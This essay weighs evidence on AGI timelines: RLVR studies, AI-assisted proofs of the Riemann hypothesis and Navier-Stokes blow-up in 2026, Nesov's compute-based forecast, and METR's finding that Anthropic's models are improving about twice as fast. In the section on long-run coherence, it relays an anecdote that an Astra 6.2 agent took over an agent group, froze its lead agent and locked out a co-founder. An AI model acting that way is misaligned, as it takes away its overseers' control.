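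Thane Ruthenis based his forecast in *A Bear Case* (2025) on this objection. He predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at certain fixed tasks but wouldn't generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to check. Tricks such as having one AI grade another might add a one-off improvement. He thought models could solve only problems whose solutions appear in their training data, and problems very similar to those. He expected reports of AI making discoveries by itself to be misleading or cherry-picked. He thought AGI would need a different approach and put it very roughly 5 to 15 years away.

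Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics "being solved". If it did, he wrote, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold. That makes the mathematics of 2026 an unusually good test of his view, but interpreting the test requires knowing what RLVR does to a model.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the sceptics their best evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared openly available models before and after RLVR, and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the trained models solved many more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved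 about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest school-mathematics problems in their tests, and found that the original model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right. RLVR seems to have made good solutions more frequent while losing some rare ones. If RLVR always works like this, Branwen's process soon stops producing gains, because each round uses up problems that the model could sometimes solve and adds no new ones.

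A later result shows how better use of old skills can amount to a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a five-step problem where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so even 128 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or 17%, and a handful of attempts is usually enough. To test this, they invented algebraic systems that no model could have seen, trained models only on single operations, and gave them chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the single steps. The training also made the models worse at some individual problems.

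Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. At a 0.24% success rate, the original model would solve the five-step problem about once in 400 attempts, so Yue and colleagues could say that it had the ability all along. That distinction hardly matters for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 29 billion attempts on average to succeed once. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. Making each step more reliable is as good as a new ability if the alternative is an impractical number of attempts.

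Newer experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported, especially in mathematics. The trained model did better than the base model with one attempt per question but worse with 1,024. On a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, however, RLVR raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (an average of 2.66, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 answers from the base model. Some of those strategies may have been too rare to show up in 16 tries.

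*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) also found small gains, from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RLVR. That's fair for the 94.5%, but it doesn't account for the extra 2.4 points. Their more interesting evidence comes from simple detectors they trained to find reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so by that measure RLVR didn't improve the model's internal representation of mistakes.

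I would expect these results to carry over only partly to the leading systems. (The models are small, and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs for only 200 steps.)

AI companies train much larger models for much longer, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the companies don't usually release the versions from before RLVR.

### Do the gains spread?

The evidence here is worse for the argument that AGI follows quickly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models that did well in mathematics, and found that only some carried their gains over to other areas. Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one improved where the other got worse.

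Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative comparison, in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies trained on mathematics problems with a program checking the answers, while others trained on everyday requests with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences, scoring the replies. They tested open-ended ability with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares replies to everyday requests with those of a reference system.

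| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended replies (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Everyday requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved open-ended replies, but less than half as much as training on such requests directly. More checkable problems didn't close the gap, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%. Surprisingly, the copy trained on everyday requests did almost as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

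So the LessWrong objection is right about RLVR but too pessimistic about reinforcement learning in general. A company can train a model on work that has no checkable answer if it has a good enough judge. But a reward model learns which replies people prefer when they read them, and a strategy that reads well can still lose money two years later. A high score on AlpacaEval also doesn't show that a model can run a department.

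### The mathematics of 2026

Early in 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch* quoted a joke by Jack Morris that AI might settle the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend away. Many mathematicians consider the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the most important open question in their field. AI now appears to have settled it.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. According to Scientific American, OpenAI says it has certified the proof in Lean. A November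 report carried by HeadTopics described the proof as apparently correct but not yet fully vetted.

Credit for the Navier-Stokes result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters here because choosing a promising method is one of the hardest parts of research to check, and it's unclear how much of that choice the model made.

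On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, after about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Checking the statement mattered because a correct proof of a slightly different claim would not prove the hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reported that a few additional checks were still running on 22 November and that the completed ones had found no errors.

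An undetected mistake is therefore unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, so a bug in one probably won't appear in another. Human acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and two years of scrutiny before it awards the $1 million prize it offers for each of these two problems. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize. It also reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof.

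These results are strong evidence against Ruthenis's picture of competence as a set of memorised solutions with a little space around each, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put in the training data. His prediction about misleading reports of discoveries has also held up poorly, though part of it still stands because a specialist picked the direction. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* reports Alpöge's account that he guided Claude to the right approach, after which it went beyond his own expertise.

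Mathematics has not yet been "solved" in the sense that would void the rest of his forecast, since 51 of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's collection were still open at the end of October. But AI has gone much further in mathematics than he expected, and he had named this as the development that would make him least sure of his other predictions.

The results are weaker evidence on whether the gains were easy to unlock. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, which cites the Guardian, OpenAI's effort took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. But thezvi reported on 26 November that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten its Riemann proof by more than 99%, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof is the kind of clean solution that Branwen wanted to use as training data, though whether Anthropic trains on it isn't public.

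### Writing lags behind

The models that found these proofs often explain them poorly. In August, Alpöge announced a result about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". In November, Thezvi said that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing in general.

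The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose account thezvi quotes, has been testing models on detective fiction in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. She gives a model the pages leading up to a scene in an obscure novel and asks what comes next. The models write better when she asks them to predict the scene than when she asks them to write it, because a request to write triggers their usual mannerisms. This supports the claim that models are more capable than they normally appear. But the extra ability isn't easy to unlock, since companies have had two years and strong commercial reasons to fix their models' prose and still haven't done so.

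Opinions differ on how poorly models do at open-ended work. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called Google's new Gemini Neon great at writing, and the programmer Jeremy Howard agreed. Piper herself found Google's latest models unbeatable at another open-ended task, running an experiment and spotting what was notable in the results. These are all personal impressions, and researchers have produced little better evidence. *R2-Write* (2026) noted in April that the effect of long reasoning on open-ended writing "remains largely unexplored".

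### How the premises have fared

The claim that longer thinking and RLVR draw out what a model knows has held up best. It was well supported in 2024, and the mathematical results of 2026 exceeded most supporters' predictions. It is still unclear whether RLVR also creates new abilities, but the answer makes little practical difference for long chains of checkable steps.

It's harder to say whether the models of late 2024 already held most of the necessary knowledge, because companies kept training new models instead of only unlocking the ones they had. Thezvi reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its pretraining has improved over time, measured by how well its models predict text. Some of the progress since o3 must have come from better pretraining, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. The Riemann proof therefore can't establish that AGI is possible without a larger model,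 particularly as Anthropic hasn't released the version of Claude behind it.

The strong claim, that gains in mathematics and code spread by themselves to everything else, has proved false. Models improved more slowly at open-ended work than at mathematics and code, and in controlled experiments they needed separate training to improve at it. A weaker claim, that companies can build judges good enough to train models on such work, may still be true. A convincing test would be whether a model can plan and run a project for months and get results as good as an experienced professional's.

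It is also unclear, for similar reasons, whether models can stay coherent over long runs. Astra's two solutions in Epoch AI's benchmark run each took 15 hours or more, but a program checked them. Alpöge's work with Claude lasted weeks, but a mathematician steered it. Thezvi also relays an account from Sy Campos, whose company runs a group of AI agents. Campos says an Astra 6.2 agent took over the group, froze its lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling it. One anecdote proves little, but such failures matter more as runs get longer and people check them less often.

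An AI company has enough chips and money to spend heavily on selected problems but, based on the cost figures given earlier, probably not enough to do the same for everyone by the end of 2027.

AGI had not arrived by December 2025, a year after o3, so the original argument was wrong at least about the timing. Anyone making the argument again for 2027 has to explain why open-ended work would catch up in the next 12 months after lagging for the past 24. If AI made the checkable half of a job 1,000 times faster but didn't speed up the other half, the job would still take just over half as long as before. The best reply is that an unusually large part of AI research may be checkable, so a company could automate most of that research first and then use it to improve the skills that the gains didn't spread to.

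## The argument from training compute that 2027 is unlikely

Larger training runs could also give models the skills that reinforcement learning hasn't spread to, but they need buildings, power and chips that take years to arrange. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, sets out how fast those runs can grow. In mid-2025 another user asked Nesov whether his view made AGI in 2027 unlikely. The user pointed out that AI companies would first scale up RLVR massively around 2026 or 2027, so it would have to succeed more or less at the first attempt.

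Nesov put the chance of AGI in 2025–2027 at 10%. He gave 30% by about 2030 (including that 10%), 50% for 2030 to 2045, and 20% for later. His median was about 2034. He didn't define AGI in this reply, though in later comments he treats it as much the same milestone as recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

### Probability per order of magnitude

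Nobody knows whether AGI needs 10 times as much training compute as the models of 2025, or 100 times, or 100,000 times. Nesov therefore spreads his probability over orders of magnitude of compute and then works out when each one will become available. Dividing his probabilities by the number of orders of magnitude gives the last column here:

| Compute | Growth | Chance of AGI | Chance per order of magnitude |
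|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of 2026, used for the models of 2027 | 10 times | 10% | 10% |
| Systems of 2028–2029 | 10 times | 20% | 20% |
| Growth from 2030 to 2045 | 1,000 times | 50% | about 17% |
| After 2045 | not given | 20% | not given |

The chance of AGI in a given year depends on how quickly training compute grows. At the recent rate of about 3.55 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years. At 1.4 times a year, which is roughly how fast computation gets cheaper, it takes almost seven years. If each tenfold increase has a 15% chance of producing AGI, the chance is about 8% a year at the fast rate and 2% at the slow one.

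Nesov gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and puts another 50 percentage points on the following 15 years. If those 50 points were spread evenly, the 20 he needs to reach 50% would take 20/50 × 15 = 6 years, for a median of 2036. His median is 2034 because he puts more of the points early, when companies will have just bought enormous training systems and will still be learning to use them well. If a few years of that work don't produce AGI, he thinks it becomes less likely that this amount of compute is enough. A median of 2034 means about 5 points a year from 2030 to 2034, instead of 3.3, and fewer than 3 a year after that.

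### Why growth should slow around 2030

Nesov measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic. His estimates for the largest systems run as follows:

| System | Chips | Cost | One pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 24,000 A100s | not given | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 (Abilene, Texas) | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
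| 2028 (projected) | not given | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

The chips at Abilene, a site built for OpenAI, can together do about 1.1 × 10^21 operations a second. Nesov assumes that a run lasts three and a half months, or 9.2 million seconds, and achieves 40% of that speed. Such a run would total about 4 × 10^27 operations.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of the largest system has grown about 2.35-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold. If spending kept up that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks no company could pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. On his figures, compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another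 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take until about 2050.

Readers of the post thought this was too gloomy, and Nesov partly agreed. One pointed out that chip production would still be growing. If chip area grew 1.3 times a year and performance per unit of area grew 1.2 times, compute would grow about 1.56 times a year. Nesov reached nearly the same rate by assuming spending would rise 10% a year, and brought the second 2,000-fold increase forward to 2045. His forecast of 1,000-fold growth for 2030–2045 also fits this rate better, since 15 years at 1.55 times a year gives about 700-fold growth, while 1.4 gives only about 160-fold. Even if Nvidia's profit margins disappeared and systems cost 60% less, that would save under three of the 22 years.

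None of this slows compute growth before 2028. If anything, a coming slowdown is a reason to put more probability on the next few years, because compute is growing unusually fast now. On Nesov's model, 2027 is unlikely because only one of the five orders of magnitude of compute growth between 2025 and 2045 will have happened by then.

A company could try to bring the next increase in training compute forward to 2027. Nesov estimated in 2025 that a system big enough to do this would cost about $150 billion, although using it for a few months would cost only about $15 billion. He expected companies to hold back part of the money because better chips were due shortly afterwards. That would limit the largest model of 2027 to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute, which is still five times what Abilene alone could provide.

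The compute figures don't account for the limited supply of text. The most efficient large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token and need more text to make the best use of a given amount of compute. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model trained at Abilene's scale would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that companies had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion. A 2023 experiment found that repeating text about five times does little harm, which would stretch those datasets to 200 trillion. A less sparse design would need only 280 trillion, so companies can probably manage in 2027. The 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times, and Nesov doubted that this would work well. The probability for the next order of magnitude may therefore be lower than his 20%, unless training on video or on the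 models' own output makes up for the missing text.

### Does RLVR have to work at the first attempt?

A new training system takes months to produce its first big model. Nesov allowed about three months for pretraining at Abilene and another three for RLVR, which put the finished model in early 2027. If a company then found a problem with its approach, it would have time for perhaps one more full attempt before the end of the year, and the user who questioned Nesov was right that this is tight.

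Nesov's 10% partly reflected the chance that the attempt might go unusually well. The models of 2027 would have about ten times the pretraining of those in use in 2025. That is a large step, since the original GPT-4, which had about a tenth of the pretraining of the 2025 models, was much worse than they were. A more capable starting model may also gain more from the same reinforcement learning, because it solves more of its practice problems and so gets more rewards to learn from. By 2027 companies would also have built practice tasks that use many kinds of tools and go well beyond mathematics and programming contests.

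Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better practice tasks are unlikely to push progress well above the trend. People who expect a sudden jump argue that companies have so far used very poor tasks, because they couldn't get enough good ones quickly, and that performance will leap once they can. If Redwood Research is right, better tasks help to keep progress at its usual pace, and Nesov's case for a surprise in 2027 has to rest more on pretraining.

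Nesov's other reason was that two years might be long enough to get some form of test-time learning working. A model would then keep updating its parameters as it worked on a new task, or prepare for one by briefly training a copy of itself. He thought this was the most obvious ability that models lacked, but warned that once companies had added it, something else might turn out to be just as obviously missing.

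### What a year of evidence should do to the 10%

Nesov's 10% chance of AGI covered about 30 months, of which 18 have now passed without AGI. Suppose first that the 10 percentage points were spread evenly over that period. The past 18 months accounted for 6 points, and 2027 accounts for the other 4. Ruling out the 6 leaves 94 of the original 100 points, so the chance for 2027 is now 4/94, or about 4%.

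But his model ties the chance of AGI to new compute, and the AI models that use it come out mostly in 2027, so the chance shouldn't be spread evenly. If 8 of the 10 percentage points belonged to 2027, the chance now is 8/98, or about 8%. The absence of AGI in 2026 is weak evidence against AGI in 2027 because his model put little of the chance in 2026.

A failure in 2027 would be more informative, since it would use up a whole order of magnitude of training compute. That would leave 90 points, so the new median would fall after the first 45. Systems from 2028–2029 account for 20 of these, those from 2030–2034 account for another 20, and the last 5 take almost two more years. The median would therefore move from 2034 to about 2036.

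Faster progress than expected works in the other direction, and it can have a much larger effect. An 8% chance is the same as odds of 8 to 92. Say that the progress seen in 2026 was three times as likely in a world where one more order of magnitude is enough for AGI as in a world where it isn't. The odds become 24 to 92, or about 21%. If it was ten times as likely, they become 80 to 92, or 47%. (Both multipliers are invented.)

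The multiplier should depend on what improved. The mathematical proofs of 2026 came from work that a program can check, and they could easily have happened even if open-ended work stays hard for another decade. They justify a multiplier above one, but perhaps not far above it. A model running a business well for six months would justify a much larger one.

### The schedule against the hardware of 2026

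By Nesov's count, the largest training systems grew about twelvefold in compute and sixfold in electrical power every two years between 2022 and 2026. They reached about 1 gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the trend implied about 5 gigawatts in 2028.

In late 2025 he doubted that anyone would build a 5-gigawatt system so soon. OpenAI had announced sites totaling 7 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years, but it planned to divide that capacity among several places and use much of it to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Only part of a company's computing power goes into its largest training run, so such announcements make the runs sound bigger than they will be.

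By 2026 Nesov had lowered his estimate of how much power was needed. Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, are designed mainly for arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is less precise but faster. He estimated that this would allow two to four times more training per gigawatt than he had expected. On that estimate, a 2-gigawatt system could do what he had thought would take 5 gigawatts, and the largest runs could stay on trend through 2028 after all.

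Money also looks like less of an obstacle than it did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, describes spending on Rubin systems as a $500 billion buildout. That would pay for three or four systems at Nesov's projected 2028 price, although most buyers want the chips for other purposes. Memory could still cause delays. SemiAnalysis says all three big suppliers, Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, face difficulties increasing production of the fast memory that sits beside each processor.

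A company's total supply of chips also matters, because researchers need them for experiments. Nesov estimated that OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and would plausibly have more than 4 at the end of 2026. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might each have 10 a year later. Their total power would then more than double during 2027, even before counting better chips. Much of the new capacity would arrive too late to train and release a large model by December, but it could still support many more experiments and much more reinforcement learning.

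The hardware of 2026 therefore supports Nesov's schedule, and perhaps a slightly faster one, but it is not evidence that a second tenfold increase in pretraining compute will arrive in 2027.

### If methods improve faster than chips

The model's weakest point is that it treats compute as the driver of progress. Better training methods get the same result from less compute, and Nesov's probabilities depend on these methods improving at roughly their usual pace. If those improvements speed up sharply, AI can make several years' worth of progress even if chip factories and power stations are built no faster than planned.

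The effect of doubling the pace at which methods improve depends on how much those improvements usually contribute. Nesov thinks people overrate them. Many improvements help only with particular skills or stop helping in larger models, and he believes the rest are equivalent to multiplying compute by perhaps 1.5 each year. A more usual estimate is 3. The table shows one year's progress, in orders of magnitude, if actual compute grows 3.55 times. At twice the usual pace, two years' improvements arrive in one, so a factor of 3 becomes 3 × 3 = 9.

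| Pace of improvement in methods | Usual yearly gain of 1.5 times | Usual yearly gain of 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Twice the usual | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Four times the usual | 1.25 | 2.46 |

Even a fourfold acceleration would make total progress only about 1.7 times faster on Nesov's view of methods, or 2.4 times faster on the more usual estimate.

METR estimated that total progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and found that training compute hadn't caused the increase. If AI progress as a whole ran at double speed throughout 2027, that year would bring all the progress Nesov expected in 2027 and 2028. He assigned 20 percentage points to the years from 2028 to about 2030, or 7 to 10 a year. Adding one year's share to the 8 points left for 2027 gives 15 to 18 out of 98, so the chance of AGI by the end of the year roughly doubles, to between 15% and 18%. A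 much higher estimate requires assuming that the speedup will grow further, or that AGI needs less than Nesov thought.

Compute can still limit how fast methods improve, because researchers have to test their ideas on real training runs, but a shortage takes time to slow progress. In a reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter guessed that if AI companies stopped adding chips and staff, their methods would keep improving for two or three years before the pace fell by half. Methods could therefore improve quickly in 2027 using mostly chips the companies already have.

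### Revised forecasts

When someone asked Nesov in 2026 whether his forecast had changed, he answered that it hadn't changed notably overall. The numbers had moved a little, however. He now gave about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032, with the first 10% stretched to cover both 2026 and 2027, and a median of 2032–2033 instead of 2034. (Taken literally, these figures reach 50% by the end of 2031, so he must have been rounding.)

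By 2026 he had become more confident in RLVR. In *Slowdown After 2028* he had taken seriously the possibility that it mostly draws out what a model can already do. He now thought it did more than that, because even fairly small models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and others had solved some open technical problems. He also thought it more likely that AI companies would earn enough to pay for the training systems planned for the end of the decade.

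The user who hosted the 2025 discussion on his page changed his view much more. He had argued then that AI was falling behind the more aggressive forecasts. In 2026, after he lost a bet on AI progress because of a high score by Claude Opus 4.6, he wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not. He said he had underestimated how reliably companies could turn money into more capable models.

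Nesov did consider that AI might speed up AI research. He thought that if AGI arrived in 2026 or 2027, it would probably be because AI had taken over routine research work, especially setting up RLVR for far more subjects than human staff could cover. But he treated this as the likely route to an outcome he already gave a 10% chance, and did not think it justified raising that figure. He wrote this before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, so his 10% does not account for progress having already doubled.

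## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's doubling refers to how fast Anthropic's models improve. People often quote it alongside the share of code that AI writes and the extra work that AI lets each researcher do, but both of those can be very large while the models improve only slightly faster than before.

### From code to progress

Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges, or adds to its working software. Tom's Hardware cautions that this figure is self-reported and unaudited. Even if it is exact, it doesn't measure how much time people save. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. If Claude did 80% of that writing, it would free 12.8 hours, but if checking and correcting its code took 4.8 hours, the net saving would be 8 hours. The same work would then take 32 hours instead of 40, making the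 engineer 1.25 times as productive.

The amount of code is a slightly better guide. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, the gain from coding agents would be more than twofold under every economic model he tried.

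Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on whether the new code is as concise as the old. In one common type of model, if code accounts for a third of the value of research, 8 times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful code has grown only fourfold, and output is multiplied by about 1.6 (4^(1/3)).

*Labour uplift* is how much more productive AI makes the people who use it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift strictly, as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who got four hours' work done in every hour, including the hours they spend thinking or in meetings.

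*AI-attributable acceleration* is the factor by which AI progress is faster than it would be without AI help. It is usually much smaller than the uplift, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose one round of research takes 20 days without AI. People spend ten days designing the experiment, writing the code and interpreting the results, and the experiment runs for ten days on the company's chips. If AI shortens only the human half, the round changes like this:

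| Labour uplift | Days of human work | Days on chips | Total days | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 1.6 times | 6.25 | 10 | 16.25 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

I made up the even split between people and chips, but it agrees with two published estimates. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a 1.6-fold uplift would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. He also reported Anthropic's view that a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace.

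The acceleration in the table cannot exceed 2 because every experiment needs its full ten days of chip time. AI could also reduce that time by making the code more efficient or helping people choose more informative experiments. In an internal test that Tom's Hardware describes, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's real training code probably has much less waste to remove. But if AI halved the chip time in the example, a 12-fold uplift would give an acceleration of 3.4 instead of 1.85.

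### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much more productive Claude makes them, and the answers have risen quickly:

| When in 2026 | Model | Self-reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| Spring | Mythos Preview | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| A few months before October | Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October | Anthropic's most capable internal model | About 12 times |

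The last two figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that METR drew on interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

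An earlier METR study that Todd cites also gives reason for doubt, because the software engineers in it greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, but later ones seem to speed them up.

That experiment has become difficult to repeat. It compares tasks developers do with AI to tasks they do without it, and developers increasingly withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore thinks its newer estimate is probably a lower bound. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put off some participants, but METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main problem.

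People's estimates also depend on what they are asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if AI helps most with tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, someone who can build a chart in a tenth of the time may build ten when two would have been enough.

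Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.6, while Anthropic's staff were reporting 4. If staff exaggerated by the same factor of 2.5 in October, the 12 they reported would really be about 5, which gives an acceleration of about 1.7 in the example with chips. Progress could therefore have sped up a good deal even if the self-reports are far too high.

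### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to get around these problems by working backwards from results. If AI is speeding up research, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

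The blogger Zvi (thezvi) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, surveys by team, and measures of how efficiently Anthropic's methods use computation and data. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and to the unreleased models.

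The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only METR's main method of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

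The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. According to Zvi, someone looking only at the released models could argue that the trend didn't change apart from a single jump with Mythos. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

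### Why faster training growth isn't the explanation

Before METR's assessment, the obvious rival explanation was that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model. Todd noted that Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that the jump might therefore be temporary, with progress slowing again once training compute returned to its trend.

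METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute has grown for years, so it contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but it could explain the acceleration only if its own growth had sped up a great deal.

The growth rates from the previous section allow a rough estimate. Suppose compute normally grows by a factor of 3.55 a year and better methods contribute another factor of 3, for a total of about 10.7. Doubling the pace of progress would mean squaring that total, to about 113. If methods kept improving at their usual rate, compute would have to grow 38-fold in a year to make up the rest. Even a 1.4-fold acceleration would require compute to grow roughly ninefold. Changes that big would be hard to miss in a company's training records, and METR had those records for many parts of the training process.

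This rules out one explanation, but AI isn't the only one left. Anthropic may have hired better researchers, found unusually good methods or bought more chips for experiments, which are separate from the chips it uses to train its main models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Todd's arithmetic supports the same conclusion for spring 2026. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months, three times the usual pace, and even the fourfold uplift that staff reported could not have produced that by itself.

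### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's guess is that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The uncertainty about the share adds to the uncertainty about the total. If the percentage applies to the extra speed, so that a total of 1.9 contains 0.9 of extra speed, AI alone gives these accelerations:

| Overall pace compared with before | If AI causes 50% | If AI causes 80% |
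|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

(AI was already helping a little before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give slightly higher numbers.)

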